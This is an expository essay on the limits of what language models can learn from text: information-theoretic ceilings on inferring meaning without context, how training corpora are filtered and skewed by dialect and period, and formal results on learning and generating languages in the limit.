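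People who write for readers know that nobody can hear them, and they make up for it with question marks, italics and emojis. A novelist can also show that a remark is sarcastic by describing the situation, as in "'I really love this place,' he said, picking plaster out of his soup." A transcript of the same remark in a real restaurant would probably leave out the plaster, so transcripts of speech are likely to lose more than books and letters do.

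### A ceiling on recovering the meaning

In Cheng and Cotterell's model, a listener works out the meaning M from both the utterance U and the context C, but a reader who sees only the words has U without C.

The uncertainty that the words leave about the meaning is H(M|U), measured in bits and averaged over utterances. Two equally likely meanings make one bit of uncertainty, and four make two bits. This quantity splits into two parts:

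$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

The first part, H(M|U,C), is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows both the words and the situation. Cheng and Cotterell assume it is usually small, because people generally understand each other. The second part, I(M;C|U), is the uncertainty that the situation removes for someone who already knows the words. If the first part is close to zero, the situation would settle nearly everything the words leave open.

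Their first theorem turns this uncertainty into a limit on accuracy. Suppose that there is a finite set of possible meanings, $\mathcal{M}$, and that a decoder tries to name the right one. The decoder works from some representation of the utterance, such as the numbers inside a language model that has just read it. These numbers depend only on U, so they can't contain more information about M than U does. If the decoder is right with probability p, the remaining uncertainty about M has two possible sources. One is whether the guess was right, which amounts to at most $H_2(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits. The other arises only when the guess was wrong, and is about which of the other meanings was the right one. That is at most $\log_2(|\mathcal{M}|-1)$ bits. This argument is known as Fano's inequality, and rearranging it gives the theorem:

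$$p \le 1 - \frac{H(M \mid U) - H_2(p)}{\log_2(|\mathcal{M}| - 1)}$$

Since p is on both sides, the ceiling is the largest p for which the inequality holds.

Suppose that "Is that your car?" has five possible meanings: idle curiosity, a compliment, a request to move the car, a hint that the speaker would like a lift, and a warning that someone is towing it. Suppose also that the words alone leave 1.5 bits of uncertainty about which one the speaker means. If a decoder that has only the words is right with probability p, Fano's inequality requires that $p \le 1 - (1.5 - H_2(p))/\log_2 4$, where $H_2(p)$ is the binary entropy of p. At p = 0.694, $H_2(p)$ is about 0.889 and the two sides are equal. For any larger p the inequality fails. So no such decoder can be right more than about 69 per cent of the time, however large it is and however much text its developers trained it on.

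A decoder often cannot reach the 69 per cent ceiling, because that requires one meaning to have a probability of 69 per cent and the other four to be equally likely. If curiosity has a probability of one half, a compliment and a request to move the car have one quarter each, and the other two meanings never occur, the uncertainty is also 1.5 bits. But the best strategy is to guess curiosity every time, which is right only half the time. Someone in the street who can see the blocked drive may have no doubt about the meaning, in which case I(M;C|U) is the full 1.5 bits.

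Cheng and Cotterell's second theorem is about meanings that vary continuously, such as shades of colour. A guess counts as right if it falls within a tolerance ε of the intended meaning. The proof picks as many reference points as will fit at least 2ε apart and labels each meaning with its nearest reference point. It then assumes that any guess within the tolerance has the same label as the intended meaning, so that the first theorem's argument applies.

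That assumption is wrong for meanings near the border between two reference points. Suppose meanings lie on a line from 0 to 4, the tolerance is 1, and the reference points are 0, 2 and 4. A speaker uses one word for 0.9 and 1.1, equally often. A decoder that always guesses 1 is always within the tolerance. But 0.9 is nearest to 0 and 1.1 is nearest to 2, so the word leaves one bit of uncertainty about the label, and the formula limits accuracy to about 77 per cent even though this decoder is always right. The second theorem therefore doesn't hold as stated. The first is unaffected, because it has no tolerance.

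### Artificial languages, Mandarin and colours

Cheng and Cotterell tested the first theorem on six artificial languages, each with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen one-symbol utterances. Ten of the utterances each have one fixed meaning. Each context shifts the meanings of the other five by a fixed number of places along the list of meanings, so these utterances carry no information on their own. The languages differ in how often speakers use each kind. A small neural network learned to guess meanings from utterances alone, and its accuracy stayed under the ceiling in every language.

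The theorem's ceiling can also be well above what a perfect decoder could achieve in these languages. In the language where speakers use the unambiguous utterances 60 per cent of the time, a perfect decoder would get all of those right and a tenth of the rest, or 64 per cent in total, while the ceiling is about 81 per cent.

For a natural language, Cheng and Cotterell used the Mandarin subtitles that Wang, Tu and colleagues had collected. They kept the 904,996 utterances with exactly one pronoun, spoken or dropped; the pronoun was dropped in 20.3 per cent of them. They fed a sample of 50,000 utterances, one at a time, to six models with between 2 and 14 billion parameters, and trained small networks to predict from the models' internal activations which of twelve pronouns the speaker meant. A simple baseline that names the pronoun if it is present and otherwise guesses "I" scored 0.85, and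 the models did not do considerably better. The theoretical ceiling was 0.93 according to the paper's figure and 0.94 according to its text.

Most of that 0.85 comes from utterances that already contain the answer. The baseline is right on only about a quarter of the utterances with a dropped pronoun.

The ceiling is doubtful, because the calculation treats each utterance as one of 13 forms, the twelve pronouns and "dropped". The models read whole sentences, and the other words can help identify the missing pronoun. In the paper's example, a question that translates literally as "Have chewing gum?", the pronoun is unlikely to be "I", because people seldom ask whether they have gum themselves. Accounting for those words could only lower H(M|U) and raise the ceiling, so a model that scored 0.95 would not have contradicted the theorem. The "true" pronouns are also imperfect. Wang, Tu and colleagues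 used a program to infer them from the English translations, with an F1 score (a combined measure of errors and omissions) of about 93 per cent. A second program, working from the Chinese alone, scored 65 per cent. That score isn't comparable with the models' accuracy, but it suggests that Chinese text contains more information about missing pronouns than the models' results imply.

The third experiment used 38,975 successful rounds of Monroe and colleagues' colour game. The models received only the message, for instance "Darkish red", and the decoder had to place the target in a three-dimensional colour space, scaled to a cube with sides of length 1. With a tolerance of 0.2, the calculated ceiling was 0.70, and every model scored below it. Because of the error in the second theorem, 0.70 isn't a proven limit. It also depends on an estimate of H(M|U) from a trained classifier, which will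 be too high if the classifier fails to use some of the information in the message. The experiment does show how much the human listeners gained from the screen, because they only had to choose between three patches, while the decoder had to consider the whole colour space.

Three of the six models had been trained on images as well as text, and two of those had also had post-training. These three did no better than the text-only models at finding the dropped pronouns. The theory would predict this, because they too were given only the words in the test, and training on millions of pictures doesn't supply the contents of a missing one. Cheng and Cotterell lacked the resources to test larger models and think the best current ones might get closer to the ceilings.

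### How much of the context is in the text

The subtitle experiment presented each utterance alone, which removed the earlier conversation, a part of C. A language model normally reads a whole document or a long exchange, so it receives some of the context. Cheng and Cotterell suggest that viewers work out the missing pronouns from what they see on the screen and from the social setting. But Yang and colleagues found that 97 per cent of the dropped pronouns in the Chinese conversations they studied could be inferred from the five sentences before and the two after.

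Their conversations included text messages and telephone calls, in which people can't see each other and have to put more into words, so the figure for television dialogue may be lower. Their figure also measures what a careful reader could infer. Yang and colleagues' own system, a small neural network from 2019, recovered much less from the text. Still, giving it the neighbouring sentences raised its F1 score from 42.7 to 46.4 per cent on text messages and from 30.9 to 39.8 per cent on telephone calls.

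Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, measured the effect of earlier conversation more directly. They used records of a game in which groups of people described twelve abstract shapes to one another over six rounds and gradually settled on their own names for them. Four models that can process images had to choose the right shape from a description. With no record of earlier turns, they did only slightly better than chance (8 per cent) and much worse than people who were new to the game. With the earlier turns of the same game, their accuracy rose to about 80 per cent. With turns from other groups' games it was only 30 to 50 per cent, and it was also low when the record left out earlier descriptions of the shape in question. So the models had picked up what that group meant by its words, rather than merely becoming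 used to the task.

In *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) got a less encouraging result with recordings of ten pairs of students matching pictures of dogs and baskets. The students got every picture right. Seven models read the transcripts and saw the pictures, and the three strongest (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) averaged between 46 and 77 per cent correct, depending on the round. None improved consistently as it read more rounds by the same pair. Tan and colleagues had told their models the right answers to the earlier turns, which may account for some of the difference between the results. Far stronger models have appeared since both studies.

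People who only listen in also have trouble. In a 1989 experiment by Schober and Clark, which the overhearing paper took as its starting point, listeners who could talk to the speaker matched the pictures almost perfectly. Overhearers who heard every word got about 80 per cent right in the first round and 90 per cent by the fourth. Those who started listening in the third round got only 68 to 73 per cent, even when they could stop and replay the recording. By then the speakers had shortened their descriptions to a few words they had agreed on earlier. Overhearers also can't ask clarifying questions, such as "The one with the handle?" Cheng and Cotterell's model leaves out this kind of exchange because it covers only a single utterance going one way.

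Some philosophers would object that text about a situation cannot replace being in it. Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, calls the surrounding text "co-text" to distinguish it from the wider context of people's lives. He argues that a language model has only co-text, and that even a camera would only give it more data to relate to other data. On this view, no description could capture the whole context, but co-text can make up for much of what is missing because it comes from people using language in real situations.

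The form in which context arrives makes no difference to recovering a speaker's meaning. A reader who learns from the previous line that a traffic warden is speaking has the same reason to expect bad news as someone who sees the uniform. Durt's objection is about whether a model understands what it reads, which a measure of uncertainty such as H(M|U) can't determine.

### Which conclusions survive

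The first theorem limits how much meaning can be recovered from a bare utterance, and more training data will not raise that limit. But the limit applies equally to a person who reads the same words without context, so the theorem gives no reason to think that people are better than machines at recovering meaning from text. People usually do better in conversation partly because they have information beyond the text.

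Cheng and Cotterell draw a stronger conclusion, that systems trained on words without their context learn "provably impoverished representations of intended meaning". They see this as agreeing with an earlier proof by Merrill and co-authors about literal meaning. But Cheng and Cotterell's theorem limits what anyone can infer from an utterance on a particular occasion, and a system may know much more about a language than it can infer from one utterance.

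If a corpus in one of the artificial languages contained only the symbols, in random order, a learner could never discover how the context shifts their meanings. If one exchange in a hundred also recorded the context and what the listener did next, a learner could work out the rule from enough exchanges. It would then interpret all the context-dependent symbols correctly when told the context, but still only one in ten when it saw them alone, as the theorem requires. Real corpora contain many passages that record context, since novels, court records and letters often report what people said along with where they were and what happened next.

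The theorem also leaves open the question that Bender and Koller raised with their octopus, which hears how each message leads to the next. The relevant quantity would be the uncertainty about a message's meaning that remains given the whole record of messages, and nobody has measured it.

Cheng and Cotterell acknowledge a further limitation of the experiments, which tested whether a separate decoder could find the speaker's meaning in a model's activations. If it can, the information is there, but the model may not use it when it writes a reply.

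A language model sometimes cannot interpret a short request reliably without more context. A user who types "Make it shorter" may mean an email, its second paragraph or the meeting it proposes. A larger model can better predict which of these people usually mean, but it needs the earlier conversation or the user's answer to a question to determine which one this user means.

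## How a corpus selects from what is written

People never write down most of what they say. If each of the world's eight billion people said only 1,000 words a day, one day's talk would total eight trillion words, about as many as are in all the cleaned web text behind Olmo 3, a recent family of language models. Most writing doesn't reach a corpus either. Text messages and school essays are usually private, a lot of older writing exists only on paper, and many web pages disappear before a crawler finds them. Developers then throw away nearly all the pages they collect.

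An event's reporting rate (its mentions per occurrence) depends on how likely people are to write about the event, how likely their text is to survive where a crawler can reach it, and how many copies developers keep. The builder controls only the first of these factors when he decides what to put in his site log.

### From a web crawl to a training mix

Many developers keep their training data secret, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes its own. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, started with 104 collections of web pages from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies web pages and gives the copies away. The collections date from 2013 to 2024 and contain 252.6 billion documents. These percentages are calculated from the paper's counts:

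| Step | Removed, % of documents that reached the step | Left, % of the original documents |
|---|---|---|
| Spam and adult sites | 1 | 99 |
| Pages that are too short or too long | 41 | 59 |
| Too many symbols or too few letters | 38 | 37 |
| Pages that repeat themselves | 34 | 24 |
| Pages with little left after the removal of lines like "items in cart" | 12 | 21 |
| Pages that a classifier does not identify as English | 11 | 19 |
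| Pages with few sentences or many suspect ones | 19 | 15 |
| Exact copies | 67 | 5.1 |
| Near copies | 23 | 3.9 |
| Selection by topic and quality | 67 | 1.2 |

Between the last two steps, they also cut long passages that recurred across pages, which made up 14 per cent of the remaining text.

The share of text that each filter removes depends on what earlier filters have left. The English filter seems to matter little here, but it ran late, when other filters may already have removed many pages in other languages. *FLUX* (2026) describes a pipeline in which the language filter ran early and removed 81 per cent of the tokens in part of a 2025 crawl.

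Removing copies of a text changes how often its wording appears in the corpus. Many copies exist only because a crawler visited the same page again, so they aren't evidence of how often people write something. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection from German academic websites, dropped 58 per cent of its captured pages because extraction failed or the text was too short, and 86 per cent of the rest were exact copies. But some copies exist because people chose to repeat a text, as they do with song lyrics and prayers. If Mańczak is right that frequency governs language, deleting those copies removes evidence. *RefinedGAW* records how often crawlers captured each text, so researchers can restore the repetition.

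Ettinger and colleagues put some repetition back, using their own measure of quality. They trained a classifier to distinguish ordinary web pages from collections of questions and answers, including people's conversations with ChatGPT. Pages scored higher the more they resembled the questions and answers, and the highest-scoring pages could appear up to seven times in the final mix. The researchers chose the balance of topics by training many small models on different mixtures and estimating which mixture would do best on a set of benchmarks. The final mix had a much larger share of science and software than the web does.

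If D(t) is the probability of a text in the original crawl and k(t) is the average number of copies that developers keep, the distribution the model learns from is

$$D'(t) = \frac{k(t)\,D(t)}{\sum_{s} k(s)\,D(s)}$$

One example in the paper drops the lowest-scoring 40 per cent of pages and includes the top 5 per cent seven times. If everything in between appeared once, the top 5 per cent would make up 39 per cent of the mix. Minimising the loss brings a model closer to D′, which no community of writers produced. This may make the model more useful. Pages that answer questions probably state more of what other writers take for granted, although Ettinger and colleagues didn't test whether their selection reduces reporting bias.

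They also collected 238 million academic PDFs, respecting paywalls and websites' instructions to crawlers. A later filter removed documents that contained personal information and were not meant for the public, such as bank statements. There are good reasons to leave private writing out, but a model then has less evidence of how people write when they aren't addressing the public.

### Dialect, register and period

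Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, argue that every language model is a model of some variety of language, whether or not its developers know which one. They define a variety as a population of texts, and they count conversations and speeches as texts. Three kinds of variety matter most:

- A dialect depends on who is speaking or writing, for instance their region, class or ethnic group.
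- A register depends on the situation. The same person uses different registers in a phone call, a sermon and a lab report.
- A period depends on when people produced the texts.

These can be combined, as in "twentieth-century Scottish novels by women".

The basic claim is hard to dispute, because any collection of texts is a sample of the smallest variety that includes them all. Grieve and colleagues make the more useful claim that many failures of language models come from a mismatch between the variety developers want to model and the one they have sampled. A model trained only on American English is more likely to misunderstand a British driver who says she left something in the boot, or a Londoner who says he is taking the underground. Such a model works less well for people whose dialect is rare in the corpus. It may also repeat stereotypes about them, because other people wrote most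 of the training text about them.

Most corpora mix several varieties, and the proportions matter most when the prompt doesn't indicate which variety the user wants. Suppose that three quarters of the English texts in a corpus are American and the rest British, and that "lorry" is 50 times as likely to appear in a British text as in an American one. The odds are 3 to 1 that a text chosen at random is American. If the text contains "lorry", the odds become 50 to 3 that it is British, a probability of 94 per cent, and an ideal predictor would then give "colour" a higher probability than "color".

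The real American share is close to three quarters. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compared 1,813 pairs of American and British forms in six training corpora. The American share was 73 to 87 per cent for spelling and 61 to 75 per cent for vocabulary. In 21 sets of post-training data it was 76 per cent overall, and American forms outnumbered British ones in every set. Models asked for British English used more of it, but some still used American forms more often. An explicit request can therefore affect a real model less than the single word "lorry" affects the ideal predictor.

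Nayeem and Rafiei call American English overrepresented, but their statistical test only compares its share with an even split. The United States has about five times as many people as Britain, so a sample of the two countries in proportion to population would be about 83 per cent American. But schools and governments in India, Nigeria and Australia use many British conventions too, so including those countries would lower the American share. Whether an American share of 75 per cent is too high depends on whose English the corpus is supposed to represent.

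### Translated and machine-written text

Developers of Italian models often use text that Italians didn't write, as with the LLaMA-based models that Nissim discusses. LLaMA 2 itself, however, was trained on a fair amount of real Italian. Only 0.11 per cent of its training data is Italian, but that comes to about 2.2 billion tokens, probably the same order of magnitude as the 14 gigabytes of Italian text used for GePpeTto, a small model from 2020.

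The machine-translated instructions that developers used to adapt these models have faults besides the broken anagrams. One grammar exercise lists *io* ("I") as part of a sentence that doesn't contain it, because Italian, like Chinese, lets speakers drop the pronoun.

Many of the tests are translations too. One has a question about the metal device police use to immobilise cars, and the right answer is "Stivale di Denver", a literal Italian translation of "Denver boot", although a *stivale* is a boot for a foot. Another English question is about the meaning of "hallux", and the answer is "big toe". The ordinary Italian word for both is *alluce*, so the translated question contains its own answer.

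A high score on such tests isn't good evidence that a model writes natural Italian, nor are Nissim's examples good evidence that it writes badly. Nissim picked them for their oddness and says most of the translated instructions are usable. Asking Italian speakers to judge the models' writing, as GePpeTto's developers did, would be more informative.

Minerva's developers trained the models from scratch, the largest on 1.14 trillion tokens of Italian, the same amount of English, and some code. That is about 500 times as much Italian as LLaMA 2 had. However, Minerva's later instruction data also included translated and machine-written examples, and some of its tests were translations.

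Developers can also choose sources to represent one national variety of a language. A general Portuguese corpus would probably be mostly Brazilian, because Brazil has about twenty times as many people as Portugal. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a corpus of European Portuguese drawn from 71 collections in a Portuguese web archive. Filtering and deduplication reduced 1.7 billion entries to 148 million.

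Developers now deliberately add machine-written text to English corpora too. After the main stage of training, Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on another 100 billion tokens, about 57 per cent of which came from sources they label synthetic. For example, GPT-4o mini rewrote Reddit discussions as multiple-choice questions. These 100 billion tokens are less than 2 per cent of the text used to train the base model. But the main web collection runs to the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out, so it must also contain some unlabelled machine-written text.

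Grieve and colleagues suggest treating machine-written text as another register, partly because people increasingly write together with models and no filter could separate their contributions cleanly. They also expect machine-written text to change how people write, so a corpus that excluded it would soon be out of date. Including it makes sense for a model of current English, but is less helpful to someone who wants to learn about people from a corpus, because a million generated exercises might reflect the habits of one model and a few people who wrote its prompts.

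### Models trained on the past

Some researchers train models only on text from before a certain date, hoping to study how people thought at the time. The Res Obscura blog post *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* compares using such a model to "talking to the collective consciousness of an era". But the model would learn nothing directly from people who left no writing behind.

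A modern model is a poor substitute because its training text covers later events and it tends to write like a modern author. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that giving a model examples of period prose didn't make its output fit the period. After further training on historical text, its output fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell it from real period prose.

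In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 54 billion tokens of text written between 1700 and 1913. Digitised books from Harvard's library supplied 97.7 per cent of the text. Court proceedings from the Old Bailey in London, which record some of what people said aloud, supplied 0.07 per cent.

Keeping later information out of a historical corpus is difficult, because scanned books can contain modern library stamps and catalogue notes. Talkie-1930, a larger model, correctly named the American president of 1936 despite its 1930 cutoff. Post-training can also introduce modern language, much as instructions translated from English bring English habits into Italian models. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues allowed only answers made up of words from a historical source passage and a short list of common function words.

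A corpus with a perfect date cutoff would still be unrepresentative. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that surviving texts overrepresent people who could read and write and had connections to institutions. Choices about what to archive and digitise can make this worse, as can errors in converting scanned pages to text.

Poibeau (2026), in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, argues that such models represent the structure of surviving archives, not past minds or populations. The paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, proposes a "validity ladder" with three levels of claim: textual, discursive and population-level. Claims about Victorian servants could illustrate the difference:

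- Textual: in surviving books from the 1880s, "servant" often appears near "insolent".
- Discursive: authors of household manuals treated insolence as a common problem with servants.
- Population-level: most employers in the 1880s thought their servants were insolent.

A model that fits its corpus well is good evidence for the textual claim. The discursive claim also requires a reasonable selection of household manuals, and the population-level claim requires knowing how the writers' opinions compared with those of other employers. More books of the same kind wouldn't show this. It is even harder to find out what the servants thought of their employers, since few servants published anything.

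*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models represent English writing from 1831 to 1930. Most of its 866 questions, which are based on 187 texts, specify a kind of writer as well as a date. One question is how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. The right answer comes from a 1922 book by an Indian nationalist historian, who stresses that Indians had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's famous memorandum. A wrong answer comes from an 1882 colonial government report that credits Macaulay. Both answers are authentic period prose, so a model that has learned only the period's style can't distinguish the right one.

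One version of the test measures whether a model gives the genuine answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. Talkie-1930 did best, with 39.5 per cent correct on the questions that involve filling in missing words or sentences. A model with the same design and training budget, but trained on modern web text, scored 18.2 per cent, so the difference between the corpora is the likely reason for the gap.

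In the other version, models write their own answers. On the hardest questions, which mostly ask for a passage in the voice of a particular writer or character, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and GPT-6 Astra 71.4, on a scale where genuine answers average 90. The post-trained version of Talkie-1930 scored only 32.9. GPT-6 Astra also closely matched the style of a given date, typically to within four years. But it exaggerated, adding "thee" and "thou" where they didn't belong and making female characters too pious. This may be partly because a modern corpus contains a lot of later writing about the Victorians, including parodies.

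These results support different uses. Talkie-1930 is the better choice for studying how likely a phrase was in 1880, which requires accurate probabilities, although Underwood and colleagues don't think any model is accurate enough for this yet. A much larger modern model is more likely to write a plausible Victorian letter, because that takes only one good answer. Neither result supports claims about the population as a whole, because the correct answers also come from surviving texts, most of them published and many by members of an elite.

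### What a representative sample would be

Trott, in *What "language" is a language model a model of?*, responds to calls for more representative training data by asking what the data should represent. The answer can be clear for a narrow variety of language, such as twentieth-century Scottish novels by women, because a researcher could list nearly all of them and choose some at random. Nobody has a list of everything said and written in English, and a researcher who had one could still sample from it in several reasonable ways.

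Three different corpora could all be called representative of English. Suppose a million people read a newspaper article and one person hears a phone call. A corpus that represents what people produce counts the article and the call once each. A corpus that represents what people read and hear counts the article a million times and the call once. A third kind of corpus includes the same amount of text from every speaker, so a novelist has no more weight than someone who hardly writes.

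Grieve and colleagues recommend dividing a language variety into its main dialects and registers and sampling from each. This requires knowing what the divisions are and how much weight each should have. They also point out that a corpus that accurately represented a society would include its racism, and suggest giving some varieties extra weight to counter this. The corpus would then represent the society as the developers would like it to be.

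A representative sample of the language people produce would be mostly conversation, with a tiny fraction from textbooks and encyclopedias. It would be excellent evidence of how people talk but a poor source of facts about the world, because people leave so much unsaid in conversation. Ettinger and colleagues favoured science and pages that answer questions, which made their corpus less representative of English but probably more informative about the world.

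## Whether a model learns its corpus or the language behind it

Olmo 3's developers kept about one web page in eighty and repeated the ones they rated highest. A model trained on such a collection may reflect the selection more than it reflects English. Veres (2022), in *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language*, argues that this is true of all language models and proposes calling them "corpus models". Their performance depends heavily on the choice of texts. For example, GPT-3's developers got better results from filtered web pages than from unfiltered ones. Veres also objects that developers who favour pages resembling Wikipedia choose edited, grammatical prose and so decide in advance what counts as good English. The new name would make it less surprising that two models have different biases, because a corpus reflects the opinions of the people who wrote it.

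Sahlgren had made a similar point in 2008 about earlier models of word meaning, which he thought captured the meanings in the text and not those in the world. In 2023 the writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. A JPEG saves space by discarding detail from an image, so the comparison implies that a language model is a compressed copy of its training data.

### What held-out text shows

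Grindrod replies that developers work to prevent a model from becoming a copy of its training text. They set aside some text as a validation set, train the model on the rest, and regularly test it on the held-out part. If the model keeps improving on the training text while getting worse on the validation text, it is overfitting, which developers treat as a fault. GPT-3's developers also used weight decay, which discourages very strong connections in the network and so makes it harder to fit every peculiarity of the training text. Grindrod takes the real target to be an "ultimate corpus" of every text that could be produced in the public language, of which the training data is a small sample.

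This is a good answer to Chiang. A JPEG of one photograph doesn't help store another, but a language model can compress texts it has never processed. A model's loss is also the number of bits needed to store a text with the model's help. The best model of the builder's shouts needs 0.81 bits per shout on average, and it will need no more for next week's shouts if he keeps asking for slabs three times in four.

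The held-out test is a weaker answer to Veres, because the validation set normally comes from the same collection as the training set. If the building firm trains a model on the site log for even-numbered days and tests it on the odd-numbered days, a good score shows that the model can predict the log, but not that it can predict what the builder shouts. A dialect that is missing from a corpus will also be missing from the validation set, so failing to learn it won't lower the model's score. A good score on held-out text shows that a model has generalised to the text distribution its developers created. Grindrod's argument also depends on the training data being representative, and there are several reasonable views of what it should represent.

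Another difficulty with the idea of an ultimate corpus is that a set of all possible texts has no frequencies. English permits both "The moon emerges" and "The moons emerge", but its grammar doesn't determine how often people write either. A language model has to give each a probability, which it can get only from what people actually write.

Still, Grindrod claims only that a language's conventions are among the regularities a model picks up, and Veres's own main example supports this. Programming languages have exact, published grammars. GPT-Neo, a model from 2021, solved few of the programming problems in one test, but only about 3 per cent of its solutions to the easiest problems and 5 per cent of those to the hardest failed because of syntax errors. Veres concludes that neural networks can imitate languages that certainly have grammars, so their success with English is no evidence that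 English lacks one. That seems right, but Veres also thinks the networks do this without learning the grammar, which the example makes harder to believe. Python's rules apply to every possible program, including ones unlike any in the corpus, so a model that nearly always obeys them in new programs has learned something about Python as well as about its training data.

### Identifying a language from examples

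Mark Gold's 1967 result about learning from grammatical strings alone comes from a theory that treats a language as a set of strings without probabilities. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe the learning problem as a game. An opponent secretly picks a language from a list that the learner knows, then reveals its strings one at a time, in any order that eventually includes every string. After each string, the learner guesses the language without being told whether the guess is right. The learner identifies the language "in the limit" if every guess from some point on is correct.

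Suppose the list has two languages, one containing all strings and the other only strings of even length. The learner can guess "even" until an odd-length string appears, then switch to "all". This strategy always succeeds in the limit, but if the answer is "even", the learner can never be certain, because the next string might have odd length.

With a longer list of candidate languages, the opponent can defeat every learner. Suppose the languages are made of whole numbers instead of sentences. One contains all the whole numbers, positive and negative. Each of the others has a lowest member: "0 and up", "−1 and up", "−2 and up" and so on without end. The opponent reveals 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner guesses "0 and up", which it must eventually do in case that is the answer. The opponent then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "−1 and up", then reveals −2,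 and so on. If this continues for ever, every whole number appears, so the language is "all the whole numbers", but the learner has made infinitely many wrong guesses.

A bold learner does no better here than a cautious one. If it guesses "all the whole numbers" and the answer is "−5 and up", no example will ever contradict its guess. Gold proved that identification in the limit is impossible even for some simple families of languages, and in 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly when it is possible. Each language in the family must have a finite set of telltale strings, and no smaller candidate inside that language can contain all of them. "All the whole numbers" has no such set, because any finite set of numbers also fits a candidate with a low enough starting point.

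Some linguists take Gold's result to show that children must be born knowing a good deal about grammar. Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, point out that the result concerns families of languages and doesn't make any single language unlearnable. A learner considering only French would be right about French at once. Innate knowledge is one way to narrow the possibilities, but children also have more to go on than sentences, such as the situations in which people say them.

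Language models learn in easier conditions than the learner in Gold's game. Their training text is more like a random sample than an opponent's selection, so the absence of a kind of string is evidence that the language lacks it. If odd-length strings made up half of what people wrote, the chance of drawing 20 even-length strings in a row would be about one in a million. After such a run, a learner could be almost sure that the language had only even-length strings. In Gold's game, the same run would not be evidence of this, because the opponent can hold back odd-length strings for as long as he likes.

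This inference requires some idea of how often the missing strings would occur if the language allowed them. If speakers used odd-length strings only once in a billion strings, seeing 20 even-length strings in a row would be uninformative. Since writers leave so much unsaid, a model can't assume that a sentence is ungrammatical just because it never appears. But a language model also has an easier task than Gold's learner, because it needs only approximately correct probabilities to achieve a low loss.

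### Producing valid sentences without identifying the language

Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's opponent but changed the learner's task. The learner has to produce a string that belongs to the language and has not yet appeared, rather than name the language. In the game with whole numbers, the learner can do this easily by adding one to the highest number so far. The answer is correct whichever candidate the opponent chose, although the learner never finds out which one it was.

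They proved that a learner can do this in the limit for any collection of infinite languages that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the numbering never ends. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that a learner can fail if it simply picks the first language on the list that fits the examples and produces strings from it. A larger language that contains the true one may come earlier on the list, and no example will rule it out.

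Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner instead builds a chain of candidates from the list. Each candidate fits all the examples so far and lies wholly inside the ones before it. The learner takes a new string from the last candidate it has reached, checking further down the list as the game goes on. This works because, as *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarises, the true language joins the chain for good after enough examples, and every later candidate lies inside it, so any string from those candidates is valid. The learner can't detect when it has reached this stage, but it makes no mistakes from then on.

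A learner may give up breadth to do this. The learner that always adds one will never produce a negative number, even if the language has many, and the general method may draw its strings from an ever narrower part of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, in which a model produces only a few kinds of output. They compare the learner's early mistakes, made while its candidate language is still too large, to hallucination, which here means producing strings outside the language rather than making false statements.

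They left open whether a learner could avoid this trade-off. *On the Limits of Language Generation* showed that a large class of models, including those that predict the next token, can't avoid it, at least for most lists of languages. Examples marked as wrong would help. To cover the whole language in the game with numbers, a learner would have to try numbers below the lowest one so far, and without such feedback it would never learn which were mistakes.

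For a finite list of languages, Kleinberg and Mullainathan found that a fixed number of different examples is enough for a learner to succeed, whatever their order. Charikar and Pabbaraju later studied how quickly a learner can succeed with an endless list, in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). According to *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024), they proved that a learner that can only check whether particular strings belong to particular candidates cannot get a guarantee that holds for every order of examples. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) studies learners with limited memory.

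These theorems show that a system could produce new, correct English sentences forever without having identified which strings are English. They concern learners with unlimited time, so they don't show what any actual model has learned. Held-out text is a stronger test in one respect, because a model that gave almost no probability to sentences people really write would have a very high loss. Giving a little probability to strings nobody would write raises the loss much less, so a base model is likely to cover most of its text distribution and some ungrammatical strings as well.

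### Why a probable sentence can be ungrammatical

Chomsky's best-known example of the difference between probability and grammar is "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The sentence was extremely improbable when he published it in 1957, yet English speakers recognise that it is grammatical and that "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" is not. Since language models give every string some probability, a linguist can't identify the strings a model treats as ungrammatical by looking for those with zero probability. Asking a chatbot whether a sentence is grammatical tests its understanding of the word "grammatical" as well as its knowledge of grammar.

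Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat the probability of a sentence as a mixture of two things. A speaker has a message m to convey and puts it into words either correctly (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0). The probability of a string s is then

$$P(s) = \sum_{m}\sum_{g \in \{0,1\}} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

To keep the mathematics simple, they assume that each message has exactly one correct wording. If a speaker makes an error with a small probability ε, and there are K possible errors, the correct wording s and a version s′ with one particular error have roughly this ratio:

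$$\frac{P(s)}{P(s')} \approx \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,P(m)}{\varepsilon\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{K}\,P(m)} = \frac{K}{\varepsilon}$$

Linguists test models with minimal pairs, which are two sentences with nearly the same message, only one of them grammatical. They use these pairs because the probability of the message cancels out when the two sentences' probabilities are compared.

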